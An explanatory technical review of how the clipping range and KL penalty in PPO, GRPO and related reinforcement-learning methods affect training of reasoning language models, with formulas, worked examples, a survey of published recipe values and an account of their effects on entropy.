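# Sensitivity to the Clipping Range and KL Penalty in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models

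## What do the clipping range and the KL penalty do?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it in post-training, which follows the long first phase of learning to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three kinds of post-training: instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and, the newest, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their skill from training with verifiable rewards.

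The model being trained is called the policy. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training shifts those probabilities. If one batch of samples shifts them too far, the policy can get much worse, and because the policy also generates the next batch of training data, a bad update harms later ones. Two settings limit the shift. The clipping range (ε) cuts off a token's contribution to an update once its probability has changed by a set proportion. The KL coefficient (β) sets the weight of a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy saved at the start of training.

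### One training cycle

A cycle begins with sampling. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for competition mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, which gives 8,192 rollouts (complete responses sampled during training). A checker then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise.

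Next come the advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than a baseline. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of these systems build on, the baseline is the average of the group of responses to the same prompt:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the correct early steps of a solution that goes wrong on its last line. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

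Then the optimiser updates the policy. DAPO splits each round of sampled responses into mini-batches of 512, which gives 16 gradient steps per round. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the same split, with 8,192 outputs divided into 16 random mini-batches and used once. Other set-ups go over the same rollouts several times. Taking several steps per round saves time because generating text is often the slowest part of the cycle, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source implementation.

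Clipping addresses a problem caused by reusing rollouts. After the first of the 16 steps, the model being updated is no longer the model that generated the rollouts, which is called the old policy. The off-policy degree is how far the current policy has moved from the old one. It grows with each further step on the same rollouts and drops back when the trainer samples new ones.

### The clipped objective

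The standard remedy goes back to work on simulated robots and video games. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, maximised the expected advantage subject to a hard limit on how far the new policy could diverge from the old one. They measured the distance with the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q),

where the sum runs over all possible actions (for a language model, all tokens). It is zero when the distributions p and q agree, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Their theory called for a penalty on the divergence, but the penalty weight it recommended would have made the steps very small, so they turned to a constraint. The resulting algorithm, TRPO, worked but was complicated to run.

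Two years later Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with something that takes a few lines of code. PPO, as the algorithm is known, starts from the probability ratio. For the token oₜ at position t, with sₜ standing for the prompt and all earlier tokens,

rₜ = π_θ(oₜ | sₜ) / π_old(oₜ | sₜ).

Here π_θ is the current policy, θ its adjustable parameters, and π_old the old policy. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token is now 10% more probable than when the old policy sampled it. The objective to maximise is

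L(θ) = average over t of min[ rₜAₜ , clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ],

where Aₜ is the token's advantage and the clip function leaves rₜ alone inside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and replaces it with the nearer limit outside.

Everything depends on which of the two terms is smaller. When the minimum falls on the clipped term outside the interval, the objective is a constant: nudging θ does not change it, and the token contributes no gradient. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through every combination. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1 or −1, the cases come out like this:

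| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 (inside) | 1.1 | 1.1 | passes, raises the token |
| +1 | 1.3 (above) | 1.3 | **1.2** | vanishes |
| +1 | 0.7 (below) | **0.7** | 0.8 | passes, raises the token |
| −1 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.9 | −0.9 | passes, lowers the token |
| −1 | 0.7 (below) | −0.7 | **−0.8** | vanishes |
| −1 | 1.3 (above) | **−1.3** | −1.2 | passes, lowers the token |

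(Bold marks the smaller term where the two differ.)

The gradient vanishes only when the token has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage pushes it. A token from a good response that has become less likely is still pushed back up at full strength. This can easily happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one changes the probabilities of others. Taking the minimum preserves this correction. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tried clipping the ratio without taking the minimum, and performance was extremely bad.

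Colletti and Holzinger also prove that a KL penalty against the old policy can reproduce the clipped gradient exactly if its coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero where clipping leaves the gradient unchanged, and elsewhere it takes whatever value cancels the gradient. On five simulated robotics tasks, the two versions gave indistinguishable training curves. The result is nearly true by definition, since the coefficient is defined to do what clipping does, and it provides no rule for converting a value of ε into a single β for the whole run.

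### A worked example with ε = 0.2

Because the limits are proportional, the same ε allows much smaller absolute changes in probability for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* gives the standard example, with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage has an upper limit of 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012, above which it stops being reinforced until the next round of sampling. A token at 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies to it or to any other token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The lower limit can be reached from any starting probability. If the same two tokens have a negative advantage, they stop being pushed down at 0.008 and 0.72 respectively.

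Raising ε does not make the limit fit both low- and high-probability tokens. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08. An ε of 0.2 lets that probability rise by 0.016, although it could rise by 0.92 before reaching 1. Letting it rise by 0.4 in one round would require an ε of about 5. The same ε would nominally let a token at 0.8 rise by 4.0, although it can rise by only 0.2 before reaching 1. Some later recipes set different values for the upper and lower limits for this reason.

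The limit also resets each cycle, because each new cycle makes a fresh copy of the policy and measures changes from that copy. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes but does not, on its own, limit how far it can move in total. A token that begins at a probability of 0.01 and gains exactly 20% per cycle passes 0.5 after 22 cycles without exceeding the clipping range. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 training steps.

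### Clipping removes gradients without bounding the policy

The probability ratio can still move well past the clipping range. Clipping removes a token's own gradient when it would push the ratio further out, but the token's probability also depends on parameters that other tokens are changing. Wang and colleagues measured this on simulated control tasks with ε = 0.2, which nominally caps the ratio at 1.2, and found ratios above 4 on almost all of the tasks. Over a million samples, the gradient of the whole batch pushed already clipped ratios further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry part of earlier gradients into later steps, can add to the drift.

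Once a ratio is outside the clipping range, nothing in the clipped term pulls it back. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, explains that this is because the objective is flat past the limit, so a policy just beyond it gets the same score as one far beyond it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states more formally that the clipped objective defines no trust region (a zone around the old policy that updates may not leave), and that a step can land arbitrarily far outside the range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) calculates that keeping ratios between 0.5 and 2 would enforce a kind of trust region; ratios above 4 are well outside that interval.

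A second limitation of clipping would remain even if every sampled ratio stayed in range, because the ratio covers only the token that the old policy sampled. Suppose three possible tokens have old probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first is sampled. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Yet the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite, because the third token has become impossible. Wang and colleagues prove the general version of this result.

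The measured ratios come from small networks controlling simulated robots, and there is no reason to expect the same values in a language model. The algebra still applies, though, and a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens leaves far more probability on unsampled tokens, where it can shift, than a vocabulary of three does.

Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the current policy and the old policy are still the same model, so every ratio is 1 and no token is out of range. A trainer that takes only one step per round of sampling therefore never clips, whatever the value of ε. Hugging Face's trainer does this by default, and according to its documentation, the clipped objective then reduces to the unclipped one. If two runs in this set-up differ only in ε, any difference in their results is noise.

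Many reinforcement learning systems for language models generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. Differences in numerical precision cause the two to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the rollouts are slightly off-policy from the start. Hugging Face's trainer corrects for this separately, without using ε.

### The 2017 comparison

To test whether clipping works better than a KL penalty, Schulman and colleagues (2017) compared several clipping ranges with several coefficients for a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy. They ran each setting on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds per task, so each score averages 21 runs of a million time steps. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a policy acting at random and 1 matches the best result on each task.

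| Method | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
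| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |

The adaptive version halves β when the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it when the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. Schulman and colleagues included the KL penalty as a baseline for comparison with clipping. They write that TRPO uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty because it is hard to choose a single β that works across different problems, or even throughout one run.

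Some limit is clearly better than none, although the unrestricted version's negative score comes from one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, on which it did far worse than chance. Clipping at 0.2 has the best score, but clipping at 0.3 scores below the best adaptive penalty and two of the fixed ones, so the ranking of the methods depends on ε. Scores varied by 0.12 as ε tripled from 0.1 to 0.3, and by 0.10 as β rose more than thirtyfold. On this evidence, the score was more sensitive to the clipping range than to the penalty, but the table has no error bars and the policies were networks with two layers of 64 units. Eight years later, *DAPO* still describes 0.2 as the default of most algorithms.

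### GRPO and the second anchor

PPO normally needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response will score and so supply the baseline. DeepSeek's researchers removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO and its use of the group average. They kept the clipped term and subtracted a KL penalty from it:

J(θ) = average over prompts of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ { min[ rᵢₜAᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) }

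G is the number of responses in the group, i indexes the responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and t is a position in that response. The ratio rᵢₜ and the range ε work as in PPO, and Aᵢ is the group-relative advantage of response i. β is the KL coefficient, and π_ref is the reference policy. In practice, the trainer estimates the KL term from the sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator matters.

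The β in this formula is different from the β in the 2017 table. The 2017 penalty measured the distance from the old policy, so it did the same job as clipping. The GRPO penalty measures the distance from the reference policy, which may be thousands of steps behind, so the 2017 scores are no guide to setting β in GRPO. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "KL regularisation" for a penalty measured from either policy, so a value of β means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

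The token that rose from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 cycles shows how the two anchors differ. Its probability was never more than 20% away from its value under the old policy, but it ended at fifty times its value under the reference policy, and the penalty grew throughout the rise. Because the penalty sits outside the minimum in the formula, it still acts on a token whose clipped term has zero gradient. It also acts on the first step after sampling, when clipping has no effect. At the very start of a run, however, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty has no effect until they diverge.

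The reference policy is not always fixed during training. The pseudocode in *DeepSeekMath* refreshes the old policy at every sampling step and the reference policy at the start of each outer iteration, which spans many such steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty then restrains drift within each 400-step stretch but does not count earlier drift, so it does not tie the policy to the original model throughout training either.

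### Entropy, mean@k and pass@k

Researchers judge the two settings partly by what they do to the policy's randomness. The usual measure is entropy, which describes how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all possible tokens and averaged over positions. Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. If one rises to 0.99 the entropy drops to 0.06, and at full certainty it is zero. A fall to near zero during training is called entropy collapse. The DAPO team ran into it with plain PPO and GRPO, where the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. In GRPO that is a practical problem as well as an aesthetic one, because identical responses earn identical rewards and so have advantages of zero.

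Mean@k is the average accuracy over k sampled answers to each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of the k answers solves. DAPO reports mean@32 on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to reduce the effect of chance on the score. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures, while a policy with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores about 50% on mean@32 but almost 100% on pass@32. Training can therefore raise mean@k while pass@k stays the same or falls, if the policy becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve and stops finding occasional solutions to harder ones.

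## Which values do published training recipes use, and how were they chosen?

Published clipping ranges run from 0.0003 to 10, and much of that spread exists because recipes limit different quantities. Recipes that limit the probability ratio of a single token mostly set the lower limit at 0.2 and the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.3. The value of 0.0003 applies to an average over a whole response. Other methods limit the weight of a token's update.

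Developers have mostly stopped using a KL penalty. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 for R1 in early 2025. The Allen Institute for AI used 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The DAPO team dropped the penalty in March 2025. Mistral did the same for its first reasoning models (*Magistral*, 2025), as did MiniMax in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). The Allen Institute had also dropped it by the end of the year, in *Olmo 3* (2025).

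Some recent recipes keep a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by domain. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.01 for agents that operate graphical interfaces, terminals and other tools, and *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) uses 0.001 for a small maths model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) use no KL penalty.

The smallest clipping limits come from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced GSPO, a method that clips whole responses.

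| Recipe | Model and task | Lower / upper limit | β | Basis for the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 7B model, maths | inactive (one update per round) | 0.04 | no reason given |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | DeepSeek-V3, reasoning | 10 / 10 | 0.001 | a lower ε cuts off too many tokens, a higher one risks instability |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 0.2 / 0.28 | 0 | an argument and one before-and-after test |
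| *MiniMax-M1* | MiniMax-M1, mixed tasks | none / tuned, no number | 0 | ablations that blamed token clipping |
| *Magistral*, Medium | Mistral Medium 3, maths and code | upper 0.26–0.28 | 0 | adjusted during the run to steady entropy |
| *Magistral*, Small | Mistral Small 3, maths and code | upper 0.3 | 0 | low entropy at the start |
| Zheng and colleagues, GSPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths and code | 0.0003 / 0.0004 | not stated | averaged ratios have a smaller scale |
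| Zheng and colleagues, GRPO baseline | same | 0.2 / 0.27 | not stated | "carefully tuned" |
| *Olmo 3* | 7B and 32B, maths, code, instructions, chat | 0.2 / 0.272 | 0 | follows *DAPO* and common practice |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | tool-using agents | 0.2 / 0.28 | 0.01 | listed without a reason |
| *Cost-Aware Learning* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.2 / 0.28 | 0.001 | listed without a reason |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | agents | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 | listed without a reason |
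| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | Qwen3.5-9B, code | 0.2 / 0.28 | 0 | "fairly standard DAPO settings" |
| Hugging Face trainer, default | any | inactive (one update per batch) | 0 | earlier studies and common practice |

### What each clipping range limits

Most of these recipes limit the probability ratio of one token. DAPO gives that ratio separate lower and upper limits. For one prompt, its objective is

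J = (1 / Σᵢ Tᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ rᵢₜAᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ ].

DAPO's objective uses the same symbols as GRPO's but drops the KL term. DAPO also divides by the total number of tokens in the group, whereas GRPO first averages within each response, so long responses have more weight in DAPO.

With a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.28, the cut-off is a probability ratio of 1.28 for tokens from good responses and 0.8 for tokens from bad ones. A token whose probability rises by the full 28% every cycle goes from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 16 cycles, compared with 22 cycles at 20%. The higher upper limit also lets a token regain its old probability in one cycle after a 20% cut. This takes a 25% rise, which is more than a symmetric ε of 0.2 nominally allows.

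GSPO replaces the token ratios with one number for the whole response:

sᵢ = exp[ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ log rᵢₜ ]

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min[ sᵢAᵢ , clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ ]

Here sᵢ is the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. If sᵢ leaves the range in the direction the advantage pushes it, every token in the response is excluded from the update. Zheng and colleagues argue that because the reward is given to the whole response, the correction for off-policy data should also apply to the whole response. Each token's ratio is based on a single sample from the old policy, and they think it mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses.

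GSPO's limits are so small because they apply to an average over a response's tokens, which varies much less than the individual token ratios. Suppose that the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token has become about 5% more or less likely. An upper limit of 0.2 corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.18, which about one in 7,500 tokens would exceed. The mean over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.05 / √1000, or about 0.0016. The same limit is then more than 100 standard deviations away, and no response would exceed it. A limit of 0.0004 is a quarter of a standard deviation away, and about 40% of responses would exceed it.

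The example gives the right direction but only a rough scale, because real log-ratios are not independent. An update that favours a response tends to raise the probabilities of many of its tokens together. In Zheng and colleagues' training runs, GSPO clipped roughly 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned faster.

Averaging does not fully remove the effect of length either. In the same example, a response of 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.0005, and the share of responses above the 0.0004 limit falls from 40% to about 21%. This matters for current reasoning models such as *Olmo 3*, whose rollouts average more than 10,000 tokens in its reasoning runs. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) raises two other objections to GSPO, that its tight limits may hold back useful updates and that using one ratio for all tokens makes it harder to tell which of them deserve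 the credit.

DeepSeek's ε of 10 is harder to interpret because *DeepSeek-R1* leaves unclear which ratio is clipped. The ratio in its formula compares probabilities of the whole output, without averaging over length, but its remark about ε concerns the gradients of tokens. If the ratio is per token, the upper limit acts only when a token becomes more than 11 times as probable, which is impossible for any token that starts above 1/11, or about 0.09. If the ratio covers the whole output, its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1.6 in the 1,000-token example, and about 6% of responses would exceed the same limit. In both cases the lower limit is 1 − 10 = −9. A ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so clipping never limits how far an update lowers the probability of a bad response.

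MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the weight of an update:

J = (1 / Σᵢ Tᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) Aᵢ log π_θ(oᵢₜ | sᵢₜ), with r̂ᵢₜ = clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

As before, oᵢₜ is the token and sᵢₜ the text that precedes it. The operator sg, short for stop-gradient, makes the optimiser treat the weight r̂ᵢₜ as a constant. Inside the range, a token's gradient has the same weight as in PPO, which is its ratio times its advantage. If the upper limit is 0.28 and a token from a good response has a ratio of 1.5, which is outside the range, DAPO discards the token's gradient, while CISPO keeps it with the ratio capped at 1.28. Lambert explains that this accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, without discarding any token's gradient.

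CISPO's cap also applies to tokens from bad responses, whose weight PPO does not limit from above. If such a token has a ratio of 3, PPO and DAPO push it down with a weight of 3, while CISPO with DAPO's upper limit uses 1.28. Because ε limits a token's weight in CISPO but determines whether the token contributes to the update in DAPO, a value tuned for one method does not clearly carry over to the other.

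MiniMax removed the lower bound by making ε_low large and tuned only ε_high, but its description of the algorithm gives no number for either. *Cost-Aware Learning* lists clipping settings of 0.0 and 5.0 for a script based on CISPO. In the formula above, these would keep every weight between 1 and 6, but if the script uses them as the limits themselves, the weights lie between 0 and 5. Anyone copying the numbers would need to check the code to see which range applies.

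The same ε can have different effects even within one library. Hugging Face's trainer has an option that computes the ratio over whole sequences instead of single tokens, and the clipping limits then apply to the sequence ratio. Leaving ε at 0.2 with this option on effectively disables clipping. *Olmo 3* also lists a cap of 2.0, but that cap is part of a separate correction for mismatched generation and training software and is unrelated to ε.

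### Inherited values

Many of the values in the table come from earlier work. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* describes its configuration as standard DAPO settings, and *Olmo 3* credits *DAPO* for the idea of a higher upper limit. All four *Olmo 3* training runs use a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.272, although they range from a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly from its base version to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The report does not explain why it uses 0.272 rather than a rounder number.

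The KL coefficient of 0.04 also spread to later work. *OThink-MR1* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, calls it a default weight for GRPO. The value comes from *DeepSeekMath*, which gives no reason for it and used a set-up quite different from current ones, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens scored by a learned reward model. DeepSeek itself used a coefficient of 0.001 for R1, whose responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

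Library defaults spread in the same way. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a clip ratio of 0.2 and a β of 0 for its reasoning experiments, and leaves every unlisted setting at the default in version 0.8 of Hugging Face's library. Hugging Face justifies its default of β = 0 by citing studies that found the penalty unnecessary and the common practice that followed. *Olmo 3* also gives common practice as one reason for removing the penalty, but adds that doing so did not destabilise training. A default based on common practice makes that practice more common, so the number of recipes with β = 0 overstates how many teams tested the choice.

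An inherited clipping range may also have less effect than it did in its original setting. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per round, which gives the ratios time to move away from 1. Three of the four *Olmo 3* runs use a single mini-batch per batch. By the formula in the report, ratios in those runs can differ from 1 only because generation and training overlap, so some rollouts come from a slightly older model. Mistral also settled on one update per batch with overlapping generation. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* uses batches of 384 prompts and a mini-batch size of 384. If the mini-batch size also counts prompts, there is one update per batch, and the limits of 0.2 and 0.28 have no effect unless the rollouts are out of date.

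### Values with an argument or some tuning behind them

The DAPO team supported its argument about rare tokens by showing that tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. Raising that limit keeps the policy's outputs more varied. The team left the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

There is less evidence for the exact value of 0.28. In *DAPO*, the score on the 2024 AIME rises from 36 to 38 when the higher upper limit is added to a system that already filters out overlong responses. This compares only two settings, so it doesn't show whether 0.25 or 0.35 would have done better. The same list of improvements doesn't include a separate step for removing the KL penalty. *DAPO* instead argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model has to move far from where it started to learn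 to write long solutions.

Mistral's researchers also dropped the KL penalty, for a more practical reason. In their experience the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and they did not think keeping a reference model was worth the extra compute. They adjusted the upper clipping limit between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable. For the smaller model they used 0.3, because it had first been trained on the larger model's solutions and began with much less varied responses. They call careful tuning of this limit crucial to stability. If so, a single published value leaves out part of the recipe, because the right value depends on the state of the model at that point in training.

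In MiniMax's early experiments, GRPO did not produce long reasoning. The company's researchers found through ablations (comparisons that change one component at a time) that the main cause was clipping, which removed certain rare tokens. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in a solution, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the rest of the 16 updates on each batch. DAPO's higher clipping limit helped less in this setting, so the team changed the form of the objective.

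DeepSeek's researchers also describe the clip ratio as crucial. They write that a low value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high value can make training unstable. They give no scores for other values with this advice, so it is hard to tell how close the best setting is to 10.

### Who reports a sweep?

Several teams mention tuning but do not show the values they rejected. Zheng and colleagues write that they carefully tuned the clipping limits of their GRPO baseline to 0.2 and 0.27, which are close to DAPO's, but they do not list the alternatives. They also do not report a search for GSPO's own limits.

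*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), which replaces clipping with a KL penalty, gives the fullest account of informal tuning. The researchers started from a working configuration, watched the early learning curves and made a few manual changes when improvement was too slow. The resulting β ranges from 0.03 to 0.60, depending on model size, how out of date the rollouts are and other settings. The GRPO baselines use a symmetric ε of 0.2.

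*MOER* (2026) reports an ablation of the clipping range for a method that gives the model the opening of an expert solution. With the lower limit fixed at 0.2, an upper limit of 0.24 gave the best results, while 0.2 led to entropy collapse. This supports DAPO's decision to separate the two limits, although DAPO uses a higher upper limit of 0.28. The *MOER* method also trains partly on text that the model did not write, so 0.24 may not be the best value for ordinary GRPO.

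Researchers sometimes tune only the new method and not the baseline. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) tried two values for each of its method's two coefficients and reported the best combination. Its GRPO baseline uses a clip ratio of 0.2, and the paper mentions no alternatives. Part of any advantage over such a baseline could come from the extra tuning.

The expense of training runs explains much of the missing evidence. The first version of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning run in *Olmo 3* took about 15 days, and a repeat with faster software took six. The developers write that the expense kept them from testing the full range of datasets and algorithmic choices. They tested changes to the algorithm mainly on maths, then used the resulting recipe for code, instruction following and chat too.

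## How does the clipping range affect randomness and exploration?

The upper clipping limit tends to make a model's responses less varied, while the lower limit tends to keep them varied. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived this from the clipped objective and checked it in training runs in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. To prevent entropy collapse, a team can therefore raise ε_high, as DAPO does, or lower ε_low, which most recipes leave at 0.2. When both are 0.2, the upper limit has the stronger effect, so clipping lowers entropy overall.

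### Why the two limits have opposite effects

Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.199 nats. If responses with the rare token score well, training makes it more likely, and entropy rises because the two probabilities move closer together. With an ε_high of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the token's probability above 0.06, where the entropy is 0.227. Without clipping, the probability might have reached 0.10 in the same round, where the entropy is 0.325.

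If responses with the rare token score badly, training makes the token less likely and entropy falls. An ε_low of 0.2 stops the decrease at a probability of 0.04, where the entropy is 0.168. Without this limit, the probability might have fallen to 0.01, where the entropy is only 0.056.

The lower limit has the opposite effect on the common token, because lowering its probability from 0.95 raises entropy and clipping would curb that increase. But the common token is rarely clipped, because the limits are proportional to each token's starting probability. A shift of 0.01 takes the rare token to its limit but changes the common token's ratio by only about 1%.

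Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (the abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), sort tokens along the same lines:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare token | entropy rises, until the upper limit stops the push | entropy falls, until the lower limit stops the push |

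They tested each cell in the table by changing how the update treated 10% of its tokens. They dropped these tokens from the update in cells where the table shows entropy falling, and doubled their weight in cells where it shows entropy rising. All four changes raised entropy compared with ordinary GRPO. They also counted clipped tokens over the first ten training steps and found that most had low probabilities.

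The clipping range therefore acts mainly on the bottom row of the table, while much of the pressure towards entropy collapse comes from the top left. Common tokens make up most of any response, and when a response succeeds, training makes them even more likely. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The copy trained without negative-advantage tokens ended with an entropy of 0.015, and the copy trained without positive-advantage tokens ended with 0.88.

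### Park and colleagues' formula

To write the argument in symbols, let u measure how much rarer a token is than the model's typical choice in context s:

u(a) = −log π(a | s) − H(s)

In the two-token example, u is +2.80 for the rare token and −0.15 for the common one. The change in entropy after one small update is then approximately

ΔH(s) ≈ η d(s) { E[A u] + p E[max(−A, 0) u | ratio below 1 − ε_low] − q E[max(A, 0) u | ratio above 1 + ε_high] }.

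Here η is the learning rate, d(s) is how often the old policy reaches the context s, and A is the advantage. E is an average over tokens drawn from the current policy, p is the chance that such a token has fallen below the lower limit, and q is the chance that it has risen above the upper limit. The change in entropy equals the effect of the rewards without clipping, plus a correction for the updates that the lower limit blocks, minus a correction for those that the upper limit blocks. If the blocked tokens are rarer than typical, u is positive, so the lower limit adds entropy and the upper limit removes it. Widening either limit reduces the corresponding p or q, which makes the correction smaller.

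This version applies to the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities. Park and colleagues derive a similar three-part formula for ordinary gradient ascent, with a different weight in place of u.

The signs depend on the assumption that, in each context, the model gives one dominant token a probability of at least 1 − δ₀, where δ₀ depends on the clipping limits, the learning rate, the largest possible advantage and the vocabulary size. With ε = 0.2, a small learning rate and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the theorem requires a probability of at least about 98.7%.

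Language models meet that condition often, but far from always. Park and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At the start, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 99%, and after 360 steps 86% did. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share on the same problems was 50% before any such training. The proof therefore doesn't cover many of the positions where the model is unsure of the next token, and those positions contribute most of the entropy. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the signs may well be the same at the positions the proof leaves out, but experiments would have to show this.

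The theory simplifies training in other ways. It treats the policy as a table with a separate parameter for every token in every context, whereas a real network shares its parameters across contexts. It is also a first-order approximation, accurate only for small steps. The proof of the signs applies to a policy one step away from the old one, after an update on a single sampled token.

Other formulas of this kind predict entropy changes only loosely. Hao and colleagues derived an estimate for individual tokens that had a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured changes. Jin and colleagues tested a simpler formula from earlier work and found only weak correlations. They suspect this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while language model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients.

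### Random rewards and cloned models

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by replacing the reward with a coin toss. Advantages are then unrelated to the tokens, so the term E[A u] is zero and any steady drift in entropy must come from clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way on GSM8K. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it, as the formula implies. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not change the direction of either effect.

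Small Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy under random rewards. In earlier research, random rewards improved the benchmark scores of Qwen models but did little for Llama and OLMo. Park and colleagues suggest that such training mainly reduces entropy. But entropy fell in all three families, so lower entropy can't by itself explain why only Qwen improved.

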